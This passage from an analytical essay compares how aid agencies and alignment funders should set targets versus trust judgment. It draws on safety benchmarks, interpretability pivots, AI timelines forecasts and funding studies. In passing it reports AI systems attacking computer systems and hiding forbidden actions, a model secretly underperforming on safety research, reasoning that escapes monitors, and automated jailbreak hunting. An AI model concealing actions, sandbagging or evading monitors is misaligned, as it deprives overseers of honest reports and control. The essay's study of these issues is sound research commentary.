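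All of this progress is in how models behave in tests. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their main checks on general ability covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method might have damaged other abilities. They also warned that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. An agent could not make 150 attempts to fix such failures in a weekend if each attempt took days to assess.

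### Scores that rise with the size of the model

A safety score can improve without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability and the amount of computing used to train them. On many of the benchmarks, scores correlated closely with both. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher score as an advance in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Similarly, a town's finance office could take credit for revenue that rose because the local economy grew.

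These benchmarks are still of some use despite the correlation. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicines is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But a manager can't tell from the score whether the safety team made a difference, because it might have risen just as much without them.

Some researchers have since designed their studies to avoid this. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after training, so differences in size couldn't produce the gain, and they didn't let agents copy a stronger model. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, because a model can be made harmless by making it useless. Their check wouldn't detect a method that raised safety scores by making the model more capable overall. Half an hour of training without a stronger model to copy is unlikely to do that, but longer training might.

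### Choosing a proxy

Interpretability researchers try to explain what neural networks do by studying their inner workings. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems closer to practical safety and measure their progress with proxy tasks, which give objective feedback and stand in for goals that researchers can't measure directly. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would make them more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

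Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. They judged each design by how accurately the parts could reconstruct the original activity and how few parts it used at a time. Those figures improved, but it was unclear how small the error had to be before the tool became useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

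Like USAID's count of people trained in South African towns, the reconstruction figures were easy to obtain but not clearly connected to the purpose of the work. The classifier test was more useful because it could produce a result the researchers didn't want.

Critics expect proxy tasks to go wrong too. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reviewer who broadly supports the new approach warned that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which is more hostile, argued that pursuing better numbers crowds out attempts to understand the model. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another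 commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps.

Goodhart's law is a much stronger objection to a proxy that a funder ties to grants than to one that researchers choose for their own use. Nanda and colleagues were measuring to learn, so they could pick their own tasks and drop any that they were no longer learning from. If a funder made the same task a condition of next year's grant, researchers would have a reason to keep raising their scores long after the scores had stopped meaning much.

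### Research that nobody can test yet

Some work may have no good proxy. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating experimental science and a weak one of evaluating philosophy and predictions about the future, where disagreements are common and hard to resolve. Some alignment research is more like philosophy. For example, a laboratory with a plan for supervising systems cleverer than its staff can test parts of the plan on today's models, but it can't settle by experiment whether the plan covers all the dangers that matter.

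In Carlsmith's experience, some people who work on alignment think this research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is irrelevant. He expects that developers will need a good deal of it to build a safe superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that they can do so without major conceptual advances, mainly through much more of the experimental work they already do.

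In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about errors made during the research. They assume that AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and aren't trying to sabotage it. Even so, the agents' work, including their assessment that the next system is safe, could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then release a dangerous system in the belief that they had succeeded. A team that knows it has failed to find a solution can at least stop. USAID's attendance records similarly made its municipal project look like a success, though on a much smaller scale.

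A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that developers can ultimately check progress in capability against measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgment to check progress in alignment. If a laboratory does both kinds of research and rewards visible results, its staff could shift their effort from alignment to capability, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of distorted effort would predict.

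Carlsmith hopes that researchers can use work they can test to get better at evaluating work they can't. One such area is scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help judge work they couldn't judge alone. To test a method, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. String theorists already know the results, so they could tell whether the method had worked. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where experts agree less about the right answer. Developers would most need the method for such questions.

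### How often experts agree

When nobody can test a piece of research, managers usually ask experts to judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree with one another and whether AI models can predict their preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

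Before the discussions, colleagues in the other pair agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49 percent. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. It was 68 percent in those cases, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

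For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. AI models scored between about 41 and 60 percent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest.

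With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score nearly 60 percent. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it put more effort into reasoning, and it rose by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time, so it probably has some skill. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance, including several released after Fable 5.

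On some pairs, the models seem to have favoured the proposal that the researchers did not. Baig and colleagues reported that Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, its overall score implies that it got only about four right. Models tended to favour whichever of these proposals answered the question better, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on these 18 pairs.

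Some of the strongest models on general tests, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE scores therefore don't simply track capability, unlike scores on many safety benchmarks in 2024. But scores on a test that mostly measured noise wouldn't track capability either, so the value of TASTE depends a lot on how meaningful the experts' choices are.

The rate at which experts agree gives a rough estimate of how often they are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is really better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77 percent implies that *p* is about 0.87, so experts would be right on most of the clearest pairs. Agreement of 53 percent implies that *p* is about 0.62, so on an ordinary pair they would pick the worse proposal nearly four times in ten. Both estimates of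 *p* may be too high, because researchers who share the same mistaken assumptions will agree more often without being right more often. Baig and colleagues used human judgment as the standard because they had nothing better to compare it with.

This is a problem for anyone who applies Honig's argument to alignment research, because a task being hard to verify doesn't make anyone's judgment of it good. Honig and Pritchett wanted professionals to explain their decisions to people able to judge them. But for most of these proposals, researchers in the same field agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins.

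The researchers had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The same model had written all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good, and experts in any field struggle to choose between options of similar quality. A funder who has worked with a researcher for years would know much more than a short anonymous proposal can show.

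The models' scores are also hard to interpret, because the models had to predict the preferences of a few people. When Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of earlier choices, the models often just looked for techniques that particular researchers liked.

Managers of alignment research could learn whose judgment to trust by asking researchers, or AI models, to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, and recording how accurate the predictions were. But trusting the best forecasters about a safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet would still be risky, because someone who forecasts experiments well may be no better than anyone else at questions that experiments can't answer.

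## How predictable the setting of alignment research is, and who should steer it

An aid project's plan usually fails because of local politics. A minister loses office, a ministry runs out of money, or fighting closes a road. For an alignment project, the equivalents are changes in how companies build AI systems, how quickly the systems improve, and what rules developers follow. A rough substitute for the State Fragility Index would be how often something happens during a two- or three-year grant that would have led the applicant to write a different plan if they had foreseen it.

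Fast change makes a setting unpredictable only if well-informed people don't see it coming, and that is when plans fail. If models improved quickly but in a way everyone could forecast, researchers could plan today for the systems of 2028.

### A forecast that lasted three months

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, revises its predictions several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

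In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

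Some of the surprise may be measurement error, because METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But if the pace does stay at twice the old rate, a three-year grant would cover what used to be six years of progress, and the second half of the plan would concern outdated models.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil doubts that AI systems can keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

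A funder has to choose between these views without knowing which is right. A scholarship for students who will do their best work in 2032 is worth funding if Erdil is right, but may be nearly worthless if Kokotajlo is. Erdil also expects rapid progress in the near term. He thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.

### What pretraining loss can and can't tell a planner

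Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for things like solving problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models and proposed it as a common measure of progress.

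In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data for METR on 13 models that OpenAI had tested on part of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year until February 2026 and 14 percent a year after that.

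That looks like a break that would ruin plans, but there are other explanations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Broader indexes of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

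A measure that barely changes can also mislead a planner. Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But in those years OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A planner who used pretraining loss as a fragility index would have called the field stable just as its methods were changing. Honig's index had a similar weakness, because it also counted lasting poverty as fragility.

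Some people outside METR think the acceleration was less mysterious than it looks. A forum user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Another user made a comparable argument about Anthropic in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

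If these explanations are right, the change may have surprised outsiders much more than it surprised the companies' own staff. Honig's field officer sees a cabinet reshuffle coming before headquarters does. But a university researcher with a grant may be no better than the funder at predicting what the next model will be like, and a funder who talks to several developers may know more. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger reason to trust researchers who work with unreleased models than to trust independent ones. Independent researchers still benefit from being able to change a plan without waiting for permission.

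### Rules that could change the work

Policy can also upset a research plan. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that developers agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety. Pachocki wants pretraining loss to inform such standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve.

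Under such an agreement, a monitoring method that a team had expected to finish in three years might determine when a company can train its next model. The team would gain money and attention, and its managers would have a strong reason to declare the milestone met. One half of the agreement is also harder to check than the other, because engineers can calculate a loss to several decimal places, while whether a company understands its model well enough is partly a matter of opinion.

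Even the measurable half could distort effort. Lorica noted, as Anthropic itself had, that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift in effort when a principal restricts one task but not its substitute.

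### An interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons would not have appeared in a plan written a few years earlier. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could investigate what had happened inside the AI systems. The team now works on detecting misbehaviour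 that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes, and still does some basic science.

If a funder had paid for the original plan by the number of network parts explained, the team would have had a reason to carry on with it. The episode therefore fits Honig's account of why freedom helps when conditions change, but it doesn't test that account, because Lindsey was describing the team's own decision and nobody knows what the older programme would have found. A shorter horizon also makes success easier to see, which may attract a team for reasons unrelated to safety.

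Researchers who are free to choose their own targets can still choose bad ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This team had chosen its unhelpful reconstruction figures itself. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda suggested that the figures appealed partly because they gave the team a number to try to improve.

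Two prominent teams are moving the same way, so somebody should also check who is still doing the slower work. Neither team is well placed to do this, since each sees mainly its own options. A funder who supports many teams can see the gap and pay someone to fill it. This is a decision for the centre, like those of the central bank in Pritchett and Woolcock's example, and the funder can make it without controlling how the chosen team does the work.

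### Four kinds of work on Honig's grid

The table applies Honig's two dimensions to four alignment tasks. Honig did not classify these tasks, and readers could reasonably classify some of them differently.

| | More predictable | Less predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to check** | Finding ways past an existing safety filter. Set a firm target and leave the method open. | Keeping monitors effective as models put less of their reasoning into words. Set short-term targets and let the team revise them. |
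| **Harder to check** | Working out fully how one released model works. Let researchers choose the route and have other specialists question their explanations. | Planning how to control systems far more capable than today's. Rely on researchers' judgment, with frequent discussion and few targets. |

A filter that is already in use gives researchers a fixed target, and they can see whether an attack gets through. A monitor is fairly easy to check too, since testers can plant misbehaviour and see whether the monitor catches it, but the next model may hide its reasoning in a way that makes the method useless. The open model in the lower left corner won't change after its release, so a plan for studying it can last for years. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether the resulting explanation is complete.

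Of the four cells, the evidence from public bodies is strongest for the upper left, where it supports firm targets. In the upper right, it gives some support to allowing people freedom and then checking their results, which is roughly what worked in Ghana's civil service. The advice for the bottom row has weaker support. There is good reason to distrust targets for such work, but little evidence that judgment works well, and alignment researchers who scored the same proposals often disagreed.

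A funder can also make the setting of a research task more predictable, which an aid agency can't do in Liberia. A six-month plan is less likely to need changing than a three-year plan, so paying for research in short stages makes the setting more predictable for each stage. But the researcher then has to show something at every renewal.

### What studies of research funding found

The nearest evidence from science on the drawbacks of frequent renewals comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compared two groups of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funded one group for long periods and tolerated early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, supported the other with short review cycles, deliverables set in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

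For example, suppose a safe project yields one useful result in each of two periods, for a total of 2. A riskier project yields nothing in the first period and has a one-in-four chance of yielding 10 in the second, for an average of 2.5. If the funder reviews both after the first period and drops anyone without a result, the risky project will end before it can produce anything, so researchers have no reason to propose it. If the review comes after the second period, the risky project is the better choice.

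HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who might have done better anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records were most like those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the team identified 73 scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995 and followed them until 2006. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and moved into new lines of research.

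This is encouraging for anyone who wants to trust researchers, but it can't show which part of HHMI's approach helped, because the long horizon, the tolerance of failure and any extra money or prestige came together. HHMI may also have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show, and weighting can't correct for that. HHMI also still held researchers accountable. Azoulay said that funders should reward "future performance, not performance today", which still requires somebody to judge performance later.

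That judgment is harder in alignment research. Citations are imperfect evidence that a biology paper made a useful discovery, but biologists can eventually test the finding in the laboratory or the clinic. A highly cited alignment paper may be about a system nobody has built, so its findings may not be testable yet. Alignment researchers may also have less time to find out which work was useful. Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists for more than a decade, while the AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to begin next year.

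The setting is unpredictable, which is a reason not to fix a plan, but the work is also urgent, which is a reason not to wait ten years for results. A funder could commit to a good researcher for several years, ask for a plan that covers only the next few months, and learn from a failed plan rather than end the grant because of it. HHMI's results make this worth trying, though Azoulay and colleagues didn't test this particular arrangement.

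At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency that funds ambitious energy technology, programme directors can select projects at their own discretion instead of following reviewers' scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with the projects that ordinary peer review would have selected. The directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. The paper found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance.

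Averaging reviewers' scores works against such proposals. If two reviewers give a proposal 5 and two give it 1, it averages 3 and loses to a proposal that all four give 3.5. A director can decide that the two who gave it 5 saw merit the others missed, and choose it anyway.

In this case the funder's staff had the discretion, not the researchers who received the money. The study supports letting programme officers back controversial proposals, but it isn't evidence on whether they should then leave the grantees alone. Finding no significant short-term disadvantage is also not the same as finding a benefit, and the breakthroughs ARPA-E hopes for may take many years to appear.

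Alignment funders should be careful about copying the directors' preference for disagreement among experts. Where experts usually agree, a split vote may signal an unusual idea. In the study of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, agreement was mostly close to chance, so a split vote may mean only that six minutes wasn't enough to judge the proposal.

### How Anthropic uses a milestone

Companies that build AI also fund their own alignment and safety research, and Anthropic publishes some of its targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set on 19 February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The goal was to have an internal method that could find as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of outside participants combined, specifically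 in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic did not tell staff how to do this. It wrote that it was moderately confident of success and had a technical route in mind, but that research progress "may be hard to predict". Staff built an automated system and compared its findings with those of people who had attacked the biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

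This is close to what Honig would recommend for the upper left corner of the grid. The target specifies a result and leaves the method open, and the people hunting for rewards give the internal team a demanding standard that it doesn't control. One weakness is that Anthropic both set the target and judged its own success, and deciding whether one set of jailbreaks is "more substantial" than another takes some judgment. Another is that finding jailbreaks is only a step towards preventing misuse, since somebody still has to fix them.

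The company moves goals to a public archive when it completes or meaningfully changes them. This is useful in an unpredictable field because managers can revise a target without hiding the change. DFID's staff might have taken more risks under the Smart Rules if they had expected changed plans to be archived rather than used to blame them.

Anthropic appears to treat its interpretability team differently. Lindsey accounted for the team's change of direction with reasons that other specialists can dispute, much as Honig and Pritchett recommend that professionals do. So the company appears to use a dated milestone for a well-defined task and explanation for a more open one. But two examples that it chose to publish can't show how it treats its researchers generally.

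### Where the comparison with aid weakens

Aid workers can often see whether their work is succeeding locally. DFID's advisers in South Africa could watch a finance office start to collect its bills, and an adviser who misjudged a manager would find out within months. Alignment researchers get feedback like this on their experiments, but not on whether their work will keep a far more capable system safe. This weakens the case for relying on judgment, because people develop good judgment partly by noticing when they were wrong. It weakens the case for targets just as much, because nobody can check whether meeting a target will keep such a system safe.

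The risk of irreversible mistakes is a reason for tighter control, but only over the decisions that could lead to them. Suppose a safety review removes a 1 percent chance of a serious error but delays a release, and the delay does 1 unit of harm. If the error can be put right and would do 20 units of harm in total, the review prevents 0.2 units on average and isn't worth the delay. An irreversible error might do 1,000 units of harm, in which case the review prevents 10 on average and is worth it. The procurement experiment in Pakistan gave some evidence for replacing checks beforehand with audits afterwards, but an audit can't undo an irreversible loss. Developers therefore have good reason to require approval before they release a dangerous system or give it new powers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a researcher who wants to drop one experiment and start another, because a mistake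 there might waste a month but is easy to recover from.

Commercial motives are a reason for outside control of companies, and they complicate Honig's picture of autonomy. Cotra (2026) describes a current example in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best earlier sustained rate. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. A company shouldn't be the only judge of this, because investors may like to hear about rapid progress but dislike the precautions that come with it, which could tempt the company to shade its answer in either direction.

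Honig expected an agency's freedom from its overseers and its staff's freedom from headquarters to go together. At an AI company, the public might instead want strict outside limits on what the company may release but wide freedom for its safety researchers, including freedom to publish bad news or refuse work that serves the product more than safety. Yet a company under strict limits may do what USAID did and demand reassuring numbers from its staff. Regulators who want candour would therefore have to protect the researchers as well as restrict the company.

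Some of the staff are now AI systems. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Honig's case for trust assumes that most public servants care about their agency's mission, and managers can get to know a person over years. They have much less reason to be confident about what an AI agent will do when nobody is looking. Supervision may also have fewer drawbacks, since an AI agent won't resign over a monitoring scheme or make a job harder to fill. These differences favour control, in the sense of checking for sabotage and cheating, but not heavier reliance on targets, because AI agents can exploit a flawed measure at least as readily as people can. Checking is also getting harder if, as Lindsey fears, more of a model's reasoning happens without appearing in words.

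Neither Honig nor the two studies of research funding tested his claim on alignment organisations. A direct test could use a sudden change such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Researchers would identify grants that began shortly before it, record how freely each grantee could change the plan, and see whether the freer projects held their value better afterwards. The reviewers would need to be unaware of how much freedom each grantee had, and to spend more than six minutes on each project. They could judge only whether a project had produced useful research, not whether it had made any future system safe.
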